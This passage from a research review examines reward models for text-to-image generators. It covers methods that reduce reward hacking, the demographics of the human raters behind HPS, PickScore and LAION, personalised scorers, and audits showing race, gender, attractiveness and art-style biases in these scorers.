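A scorer may react strongly to changes in an image that people can barely see. Researchers exploit the same weakness in image classifiers with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, reduce this sensitivity by replacing an image's score with the lowest score among very similar images:

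$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta)$$

Here *x* is the image, δ is a small change to it, and ρ limits the size of the change. An image on a narrow peak loses most of its advantage, because a slight change sharply lowers its score. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and computes the training gradient there. It makes a similar adjustment to the generator's weights, and it doesn't require retraining the scorer.

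Kim and Sim used several methods to train on HPS v2 and checked the results with PickScore and ImageReward. AlignProp, a back-propagation method, lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's average PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but with flattening it raised the score to 21.53. ReFL already worked well without flattening, which increased its PickScore only from 21.96 to 22.13.

The HPS v2.1 score rose too, from 24.93 to 32.02 for AlignProp. Flattening may therefore have improved training in general, rather than making the scorer harder to exploit. A comparison at equal HPS scores would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 raters, but they acknowledge it was too small for definitive conclusions.

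Even if flattening works as intended, it addresses only narrow peaks in the score. A broad preference for vivid colour would remain, since a slightly altered vivid image is still vivid. The method also needs the scorer's gradient, so it doesn't directly apply to an object detector or a multimodal judge that answers in words.

### Rewarding variety

To protect variety, *GARDO* increases the advantage of good images that also differ from the others. It multiplies the advantage by a positive number, which can't change its sign, instead of adding a bonus. If a badly distorted image had an advantage of −1, adding a bonus of 1.5 would raise it to 0.5 and encourage more distortion.

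*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses a reward that depends on the distribution of the generator's images. The paper compares models at the same reward, for example 0.95 on GenEval. This avoids a common weakness in this field, where a method can look safer just because it learns more slowly. The paper measures variety and drift from the original model over 64 images per prompt, and tests the baseline with several KL penalty strengths. It excludes measurements from any image encoder used in the reward, or from closely related encoders.

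### Retraining the scorer on newer images

A scorer trained on current images should have fewer weaknesses for a current generator to exploit. *HPSv3++* updates HPSv3 with 212,000 preference pairs from Qwen-Image. For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of six images, once for faithfulness to the prompt and once for aesthetics. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as they do when a scorer guides a generator's training.

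The new labels helped mainly on images similar to the ones labelled. They raised accuracy on held-out Qwen-Image pairs from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for faithfulness. On the older HPDv3 test set, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. It rose to 86.7% only after a second stage of training, which added unlabelled images from several generators at different points in their training. The final scorer also factors in how capable the generator seems and how far along its training is.

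In the user study, 12 annotators compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and preferred the one trained with HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons. Because judgements of the same pair tend to agree, they can't be treated as independent. Treating the 100 prompts as the sample gives a sampling error of about ±8 points, compared with about ±2 for 1,200 independent judgements (the total if every annotator judged every pair). The version trained with HPSv3++ is still clearly ahead with the larger error.

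The study is large enough to show that people preferred one trained model to the other on prompts like these, but it can't show that the result would hold for another generator, or even for a second training run. It also left out the original Qwen-Image, so HPSv3++ might have improved the images or just damaged them less than HPSv3 did. The researchers add that the visual difference was less obvious under gentler training settings and that both scorers were more prone to hacking under aggressive ones.

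Automatic metrics from longer training give a mixed picture:

| Generator and scorer | CLIP similarity at steps 0, 300, 500 | GenEval at steps 0, 300, 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3 | 0.281, 0.279, 0.276 | 0.947, 0.964, 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ | 0.281, 0.281, 0.261 | 0.947, 0.976, 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | 0.271, 0.271, 0.263 | 0.870, 0.880, 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ | 0.271, 0.265, 0.246 | 0.870, 0.904, 0.903 |

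FLUX.1-dev kept its gains on object checks when trained with HPSv3++ but fell below its starting point with HPSv3. However, CLIP similarity dropped further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3 on both generators. On Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ was ahead on both metrics at step 300 and behind on both at step 500. A user study at step 500 might have had a different result.

Other new scorers have not prevented the decline either. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared training on its own scorer with training on another, and visible artefacts appeared around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces became rigid and turned to the front, and invented details accumulated. Ban and colleagues trained their preference scorer on votes cast up to June 2026, covering more than 100 generators. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the scorer less sensitive to such features. When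 they trained FLUX.2-dev on this scorer alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined.

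## Who supplied the judgements, and does it matter who is asked?

The people who supplied judgements for the main scorers were mostly young adults, where their ages are known. Several developers recorded almost nothing about their raters. Studies that compare groups of raters find small average differences between groups and much larger differences between individuals in the same group. A scorer fitted to one person's past choices predicts that person's later choices noticeably better than a shared scorer does, at least for people with enough recorded choices.

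### What the developers recorded

| Scorer | Who judged | What is known about them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Members of a photography contest site, 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers | No demographics |
| ImageReward | Annotators hired through a professional annotation company | Most had at least a college-level education |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | No demographics |
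| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Gender, age, education and employment |
| HPSv3 | 9 to 19 raters for each new pair, Midjourney users, and the raters of three older datasets | Gender, age and some occupations, for the new pairs only |

Wu and colleagues give the fullest description of their annotators. Their team for HPS v2 consisted of 50 labellers and seven checkers, 32 of them women and 25 men. Fifty of the 57 were 35 or younger, 42 had been to college and another eight to university. The labellers earned 20 yuan an hour (about three US dollars) and the checkers 25. If the labellers shared the work equally, each ranked about 2,150 groups of images and supplied about 2% of the training labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may carry the biases of these 57 people.

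Some raters read the prompts in machine translation. The guide warned them that capitalised names might be mistranslated and advised them to look up unfamiliar terms online. A rater who didn't recognise a mistranslated name could still judge how good the image looked, which the guide told them to put first.

To be hired, applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers compared the results with their own answers. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. In total, 61% of applicants were hired. None had special training in art. Wu and colleagues call them average annotators but list them as "Expert" in their comparison of datasets.

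For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the raters were women, 89% were between 18 and 40, and the group included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues consider the age profile an advantage because such raters know current fashions, but they don't give the number of raters or their countries. The figures cover only the 652,000 newly annotated pairs, or 43% of the training data. Another 150,000 pairs came from the choices of Midjourney users, and the rest from the older datasets.

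The entry test for HPSv3, which required applicants to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, selected for taste as well as care. An applicant who agrees with the artists on 90% of such pairs passes 96% of the time, while an equally careful applicant who agrees on 65% passes 12% of the time. The resulting ratings can't show how artists' preferences differ from other people's, because the test removed many of the people who disagreed with the artists.

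PickScore's raters selected themselves by answering a call on social media in 2023 to try an image generator. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord account, banned users who made judgements unreasonably fast, and initially limited each user to 1,000 interactions. By publication, 6,394 people had used the app, though the training set contains the choices of only 4,375. The raters were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than the general public, but without demographic data nobody can check how else they differed.

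### How LAION's predictor came about

Taylor and colleagues used trace ethnography, which pieces together what people did from the documents they left behind, to reconstruct how the LAION predictor was made. Their sources included the announcement, the code, the datasets and a ten-minute video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann. They found the video, which was unlisted and so didn't appear in search engines, through LAION's public chat server. It led them to the logo ratings, which had one sentence of documentation.

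The contest photographs and their votes come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site, and date from 2002 to 2012. Less than a third of the world's population was online then, so Taylor and colleagues infer that the votes mostly reflect the taste of western photographers. The ratings of generated images came from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of them. According to that collection's documentation, the raters probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

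The predictor learns one average per image, however many people rated it, so these few enthusiasts had a large influence. Generated images make up 34% of the training set. If the top 50 raters' share of the labels matches their share of the ratings, they supplied about 30% of all the training targets. The contest voters' roughly 54 million votes determined only 60% of the targets.

Schuhmann made several design choices according to his own taste. He chose the network by looking at its rankings, and he included each of the three collections once because that looked best to him. He presented the predictor as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

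Taylor and colleagues suggest that this history explains why the predictor favours realistic western and Japanese art. That is plausible, but documents alone can't show which part of that history caused which preference. Retraining the predictor without one of the collections would be a more direct test.

### Do groups of people judge images differently?

The best-controlled comparison concerns harm rather than beauty. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters viewed 1,000 generated images with their prompts and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image, both to themselves and to others. Each image received about 32 ratings.

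The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher harm score than a rater from the second. If the groups did not differ, this probability would be 0.5.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant but small. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a probability of 0.57 would mean their averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Whether a rater was Black or White would then explain about 1.5% of the variation in their scores. The age difference is too small to matter in practice.

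Individuals disagreed far more, with an overall agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low partly because Rastogi and colleagues prioritised images on which an earlier set of trained raters had disagreed. They also divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. The highest ratio was 1.39, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, while the ratio for men was 0.98. If a group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 would put agreement among its own members at only 0.33. A rater's demographic group is therefore a poor guide to how that person will judge a particular image.

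Small average differences can still change the verdict on some images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each, as a group, flagged 24 to 28 as biased that the other raters passed. But each image had only about six ratings from any one ethnicity, so repeated draws of five reused nearly the same people. Some of these disagreements may therefore reflect the views of a few individuals rather than the group.

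Most preference scorers don't measure harm, and differences in what people find harmful may not carry over to what they find attractive. *CulturalFrames* (2025) comes somewhat closer, because it asked raters in several countries how well generated images met cultural expectations. The average scores of the youngest and oldest raters differed by 0.07, compared with 0.01 for random groups. Agreement within countries ranged from 0.24 to 0.42, so here too people from the same country often disagreed.

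Age may also affect how much people like vivid colour. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, with around 15 people rating each image. They trained a scorer that takes a person's demographics into account, then used it to refine prompts for different age groups. The images for younger groups were more saturated. Maerten and colleagues conclude that shared scorers reward saturation because of who rated their training images.

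HPS v2 fits this explanation, since its raters were young and its training data favours vivid images, but the evidence is indirect. Maerten and colleagues measured what their scorer predicted for each age group, not which images each group chose. HPS v2 and PickScore differ in their instructions, prompts and images as well as their raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of age. A direct test would give younger and older raters the same image pairs and instructions.

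The judgements of general multimodal models can resemble one group's more than another's, even though these models have no panel of raters to describe. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to judge 31,220 photographs and compared the answers with those of 438 people. When the prompt didn't mention a viewer, the models' judgements of quality and beauty were often closest to those of women, people aged 22 to 25 and people with a university education. The alignment score measures each group against the average of the groups, so it shows which group came closest but not how well the models matched any of them. The oldest age band ended at 40, so the result doesn't extend to older people.

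When asked to name the emotion an image evoked, the models gave answers closest to women's by default, but their answers moved towards men's when the prompt gave the viewer's gender. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the models react to identity cues instead of being neutral. Newer models may behave differently from the ones they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Scorers for one person

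If most of the variation lies between individuals, fitting a scorer to one person should help more than fitting it to a demographic group. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal scorers on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, using 50 held-out comparisons from each.

They started with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and compressed them into 50 dimensions. A network gives every image a score on each dimension, and the personal score is a weighted sum:

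$$r_u(c, x) = \lambda_u \cdot s(c, x), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u$$

Here *c* is the prompt, *x* the image and *s* the list of 50 scores. The weights λ for user *u* consist of a part *G* that all users share and a personal part *b*. Fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model and penalises large values of *b*, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the shared ones.

Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for shared weights, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. Across groups of users with different amounts of training data, the gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points, and even users with only 11 to 20 training comparisons benefited. The test set had more than 31,000 pairs, so sampling error can't explain a gain this large.

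However, part of the gain may come from overlap between the training and test pairs rather than from learning a user's taste. The winning image in the Pick-a-Pic app stays on for the next comparison, so the same image can appear in both sets unless all comparisons from a session are kept in one set. A personal scorer can then do well by learning what the user wanted from one prompt, which may not help with the next. The 631 users were also unusually active, since each needed at least 61 recorded comparisons to be included.

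Maerten and colleagues found a smaller gain for people new to their scorer. The scorer used 15 rated images from each of 27 new users to match them to the users in its training data with the most similar taste. It ordered 66.3% of the new users' image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Even this two-point gain may not come from personalisation, because the scorer, unlike HPSv3, was trained on the same kind of images and ratings as those in the test.

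A better test uses image pairs that two users ranked in opposite ways. A shared scorer must be wrong about one of them, so it can't beat 50% when the opposing choices are equally common. The personal scorer got 61.4% right for users it had trained on and 55.2% for new ones, so it learns something about individual taste, but not much from 15 ratings.

Maerten and colleagues also checked whether people prefer images made for them. A language model rewrote prompts over several rounds, keeping the version whose image scored highest. Participants then compared the results blind, in 7,650 comparisons over 18 prompts. The ratings below are on an Elo scale:

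| Image | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Optimised for the participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, another shared scorer | 922 |

By these ratings, an image made for the participant would beat the original 57% of the time, and an image made for someone else would beat it 53% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement in rating therefore came from qualities that several people liked. The images covered only six users' tastes, and the scorer had trained on all six.

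Bai and colleagues report a larger gain, but they used GPT-5.5 to judge the images instead of people. GPT-5.5 built a profile of each user from ten recorded choices, then chose the personalised image over the original 63.0% of the time. PickScore, HPS, CLIP similarity and the aesthetic scorer showed no consistent improvement. These results would be expected if the images had moved towards individual tastes in different directions, but also if GPT-5.5 had misjudged what the users like.

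### How a 60/40 split becomes one confident score

Suppose that for a certain prompt, 60% of people prefer a vivid image A and 40% a muted image B, and that everyone feels strongly. A scorer that learns from individual choices will place A ahead by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.41 correctly predicts that 60% of people will choose A. The size of the gap still reflects the share of people who prefer B.

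Disagreement among raters can disappear when developers combine votes before training. Suppose 60% of people prefer image A to image B. If nine people judge each such pair and the majority decides the label, A wins 73% of the time. With 19 people, A wins 81% of the time, and the scorer learns a score gap of about 1.5 instead of 0.41, even though people's preferences are the same.

Keeping only pairs with high agreement has an even stronger effect. If 60% of people prefer image A to image B, nine raters will all agree only about 1% of the time, and when they do, they will choose A 97% of the time. The few contested pairs that pass a filter requiring all nine to agree therefore look almost unanimous. Ma and colleagues' rule for HPSv3 is more complicated, but it also keeps only pairs with very high agreement.

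Even an accurate gap of 0.41 can exclude the images the minority prefers once a developer optimises for the score. Best-of-N selection always picks A when the candidates are A and B. If a generator makes A and B equally often and its developer then trains it on this score with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the odds of A grow in the ideal case by a factor of $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58. The generator then makes A 98% of the time.

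Before training, everyone gets the image they prefer half the time. After training, people who prefer A get it 98% of the time, and people who prefer B get it 2% of the time. The average across all users rises from 50% to 60%, so a user study that reports only the average would make the training look successful.

### One score or several?

The main argument for using a single score for everyone is that people agree on a lot. Nearly everyone prefers a face without distortions, and pooling many people's choices averages out carelessness and passing moods. A shared scorer can predict a stranger's choice better than another person can. It also works for users with no history, gives researchers a common way to compare generators, and avoids the need to store personal preferences, which Bai and colleagues warn may reveal sensitive information.

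The argument for several scores is strongest when a small group has a particular stake in the images. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes scorers for three disability communities: people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each community had already built a library of photographs showing how its members want to be portrayed. A chosen representative then rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a multimodal model on these ratings.

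The table shows rank correlations with the representatives' ratings of new images:

| Community | HPS v2 | Community's own scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision impairments, Kenya | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.17 | 0.50 |

On this measure, a scorer with a correlation of 0.50 orders about 75% of image pairs correctly if there are no ties, while one with 0.02 is close to guessing. The representatives judged how well an image portrayed them, not how much they liked it, so HPS v2's low figures don't show that it predicts these communities' general taste badly. The community scorers also had higher correlations than LLaVAScore, the best of the ready-made metrics, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 90 to 120 test images per community.

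The community scorers were useful as filters. They let through 20% to 50% of the images that the representatives had rated poor and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. An untrained version of the same model let through 95% to 100% of the poor images.

A community's score can also hide disagreement among its members. Each scorer learned from the ratings of one representative, who had first worked to build consensus with other members. The researchers did this to respect the community's own choice of spokesperson, but it means we don't know how many members would give the same ratings. The representative of the Kenyan group for people with vision impairments also rated some images twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some apparent differences in taste between people may therefore be inconsistency within one person, which a personal scorer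 can't predict.

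## Which people and which art do the scores favour?

In one audit from 2026, HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people higher. In another, the LAION predictor gave its highest scores to realistic pictures of landscapes, city streets and faces. Most preference scorers also favour attractive faces. This bias seems to come from training on people's choices, which can also make a scorer favour men or women. The findings on race are harder to explain, because HPS ranked ethnic groups differently in a study that used other images.

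### Raising the score by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues first tested what happens to the people in an image when a scorer guides the generator. They used ReNO, a form of noise search that repeatedly adjusts the starting noise in the direction that raises the score. They made 100 adjustments on each of three generators that turn noise into a finished image in a single step (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α).

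Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-body photos of men or women, often with an ethnicity and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. They used a classifier to sort the images into four levels of sexual content and flagged everything above the lowest. Raising PickScore increased the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. No other objective had a larger effect. They acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some bodies more readily than others, so they also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person. This share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

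Changing the noise can alter an image whatever the objective, so the researchers also ran a control objective that involves no human judgements. It depends only on the amount of fine detail in small blocks of pixels, the kind that JPEG compression discards. The main paper describes the control as adding this detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards removing it. In either case, PickScore's larger effect suggests that noise optimisation alone didn't cause the increase. Comparisons between scorers are less reliable because ReNO multiplies each score by its own weight, such as 5 for HPS and 0.05 for PickScore, so the optimisation pressure may have differed between them.

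A second test used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", for 15 occupations. The generators rarely produce a varied set of people for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that gave, for example, a Black female doctor. They then raised the score and compared the race and gender labels before and after. With HPS, 89.2% of the images first labelled non-White changed to White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP similarity. Nearly all the images first labelled White stayed that way. More than 39% of the women also changed to men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

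The researchers then reversed the objective to lower the scores. Black, Latino and Asian subjects mostly kept their labels, and with HPS and ImageReward some other subjects became Black. The direction of the change therefore depends on the score. If optimisation simply returned every image to the generator's usual output, lowering the scores should also have produced White faces.

The reversal may occur because the scorers respond to how natural an image looks, rather than to race itself. The starting noise came from 400 steps of search, which may have left some images looking unnatural. If a scorer rewards natural-looking images, raising its score would push these images back towards what the generator draws best, which for these prompts is mostly White people, and lowering the score would push them away. Starting from non-White images that the generator made without a search would test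 this explanation.

The race labels also depend on CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits for each of eight groups, then gave each generated image the label of the closest average. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. But the generated images show people at work, so a change in lighting or background could change the label. The search for starting noise also used a CLIP model, and HPS is built on another. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain why HPS changed so many more labels than CLIP similarity did, but the exact percentages are uncertain. People could check them by labelling a sample of the images.

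### Scoring matched images

The second part of the audit involves no optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing collections of synthetic images, each containing sets that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. CausalFace has faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in occupations and other settings. For every scorer, collection and prompt, the researchers standardised the scores and fitted

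$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

Here β₁ is the effect of race, β₂ is the effect of gender, and β₃ is how much the gender effect differs between races. If β₂ is 0.3, images of women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than images of men. The researchers counted a coefficient as significant at p < 0.05. About one in 20 coefficients would be significant by chance even if the scorers ignored race and gender, so the size and consistency of the effects are better evidence than the number of significant results.

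On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. For each occupation, the scorers tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They also favoured men in many majority-female jobs, but did not favour women in majority-male ones. The effects were strongest on CausalFace, where the images show little besides a face for the scorer to connect with a word like "nurse". A uniform or a workplace in the background seems to reduce the effect.

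This link to occupations may come from captioned web images rather than from raters. The five scorers in this part of the audit included CLIP similarity and VQAScore, which were not trained on human preferences between images. If the word "nurse" appears mostly with pictures of women in a model's training data, the model will score a picture of a woman as a better match for a caption containing that word.

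HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for negative prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". If the scores reflected an association between White people and good qualities, negative prompts should have reversed the order, so the preference seems to depend more on the image than on the prompt. VQAScore's rankings did fit such an association, with White subjects highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. PickScore's differences between races were smaller.

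The HPS and ImageReward rankings could have another explanation, because the images within a set differ in more than race. They also vary in details such as earrings, facial hair and small parts of the background. Averaging over many sets cancels random differences, but not those correlated with race. If the generator used for a collection drew White faces with fewer flaws, a scorer that responded only to flaws would also rank White subjects highest. Human ratings of the same images' technical quality, made without regard to who is in them, would show whether this happened.

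### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested raters and scorers separately. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. The main analysis compared only the real faces in each set, to exclude flaws left by a generator. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked for "image fidelity/quality", and the effect was stronger when they asked for aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

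Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with each scorer's output. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and it disappeared when each image had its own detailed caption. This fits ImageReward's annotation guide, which put less emphasis on personal taste. An edit can change other things in the image, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness labels on two collections of real photographs (0.35 in both).

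The preference for attractive faces can override a prompt. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 steps of noise optimisation with HPS v2.1 raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's images from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a network trained on human labels. In a related test on 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. ImageReward had the opposite effect in the occupation test, so optimisation doesn't favour the same gender with every scorer and prompt.

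Mannering and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which adds a multiple of the estimated attractiveness to the score to cancel the bias. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. This method can only be used for a known bias that can be measured. The network that estimates attractiveness also reflects the tastes of the people whose ratings it learned from.

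### Does this happen in ordinary use?

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any use of these scorers, including best-of-N selection and the filtering of training data, favours some demographic groups over others. That is plausible, but noise optimisation probably exaggerates the effect. Suppose half of a generator's images for a prompt show someone from group A and half someone from group B, and a scorer rates the group A images 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. The highest-scoring of 100 images would then show someone from group A about 62% of the time, which is a real skew but far from the near-total conversion that HPS produced in the noise experiment.

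Training a generator on a scorer can have larger effects. Mannering and colleagues trained a face generator on PickScore and compared 1,000 images made from the same random seeds before and after training. Many non-White faces became White, and faces tended to become younger and more feminine. A classifier trained on a separate collection of faces labelled the images, so the result doesn't depend on Abdel Magid and colleagues' CLIP labels. However, the generator made only faces, and every image had the same generic caption.

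In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator on three scorers. They also measured each scorer's gender gap directly, using still images of men and women doing the same 42 activities. The percentages below are converted from their published bias measures.

| Scorer used for training | Scorer's gap in favour of men (standard deviations) | Men in the videos (%) | White people in the videos (%) |
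| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | – | 90 | 89 |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96 | 87 |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61 | 93 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 | 88 |

Training with each scorer shifted the gender balance of the generated videos toward the gender that scorer favours. HPS v2.1 and PickScore, which slightly favour women, made the videos more balanced only because the original generator showed so many men. A larger gender gap in a scorer did not reliably produce a larger shift. Training also made a person's apparent gender more consistent from frame to frame, which made any remaining imbalance steadier.

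The ethnic mix changed little. With HPS v2.1, the White share rose from 89% to 93%, with a sampling error of about ±3 points on each figure. The original videos were already so heavily White that the share had little room to rise. Cai and colleagues describe HPS v2.1 as improving the balance for White people, but their measure compares each group with an equal share among only the groups that appeared, and the number of those groups fell from four to two. The models that labelled the videos also matched the human majority on ethnicity only 83% of the time, compared with 99% for gender.

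### Which art passes the threshold?

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, the threshold for LAION's most selective subset. None of these came from the museum's departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The table shows these departments and four others.

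| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or higher | Scored 6.5 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
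| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates western art above art from most of the world, except Japanese prints, but much of the difference seems to be between flat pictures and photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art, though central to the western tradition, has the lowest median score in the museum. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. At that rate, the three departments that hold African, Egyptian and Islamic art would be expected to have about one such image of this art between them, and they have none. Islamic art reached 6 more often than European sculpture and decorative arts did.

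Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings, for example Persian miniatures with European pictures of similar subjects. Whatever the cause, a developer who keeps only images scoring above 6.5 loses nearly all of these objects.

The 177 high-scoring images are also a narrow selection of two-dimensional art. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. The Japanese artists Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177.

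Among paintings from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, mostly by western artists, the predictor strongly favoured realistic scenes. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both painters of French city streets. Only one of Picasso's 762 works reached that score, and none of Dalí's 479 or the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Overall, 11.7% of city scenes reached it, against 3.8% of landscapes. This gap may be due mostly to the style of Cortès and Blanchard, because if all their works count as city scenes, the rate for the remaining city scenes is only 3.9%.

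Many people may well prefer a picture of a glowing Paris street to a Cubist portrait, so these scores aren't necessarily errors. They become a problem when developers treat them as a measure of artistic quality or use them to decide which styles a generator learns.

HPSv3 also gives low scores to some deliberate artistic choices. *Position* took 2,928 photographs with effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure and wrote prompts that asked for those effects. For comparison, a generator made clean images from prompts without them. When HPSv3 scored both images against the prompt that asked for the effect, the clean image scored an average of 5.90 points higher. The photographs came from an older online collection, so lower technical quality may account for some of the gap. The paper also reports an average score of 5.86 for about 10,000 real paintings, below most modern generators. This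 is weaker evidence, because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts.

Captions give a rough picture of which people pass the LAION threshold. Taylor and colleagues compared LAION images scoring 6.5 or higher with all those scoring at least 4.5, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{term and pass})}{P(\text{term})\,P(\text{pass})}$$

The value is zero if a term appears in captions above the threshold as often as expected, and positive if it appears more often. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 captions above the threshold. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ people passed the threshold less often than expected. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

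A caption is only a loose guide to who is in the picture. The search for "white" would also find white walls and white dresses. The choice of websites could also affect the results, since 25 sites supply 52% of the images above the threshold, and several of them are places where artists and photographers share or sell their work. If portraits of women are common there, women could be over-represented even if the predictor doesn't favour them over men in otherwise similar pictures. Comparing captions within each site would help separate the effect of the sites from that of the predictor.

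In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) argue that evaluating cultural authenticity is becoming more important and propose a scorer designed to account for culture.

### Raters, training images or backbone?

A scorer can acquire a bias in at least three ways. Raters may prefer certain people or styles. The training images may show one group with fewer flaws than another, so the scorer learns to treat that group as a sign of quality even if the raters cared only about flaws. Or the backbone may associate certain people or styles with quality before it is trained on any human choices.

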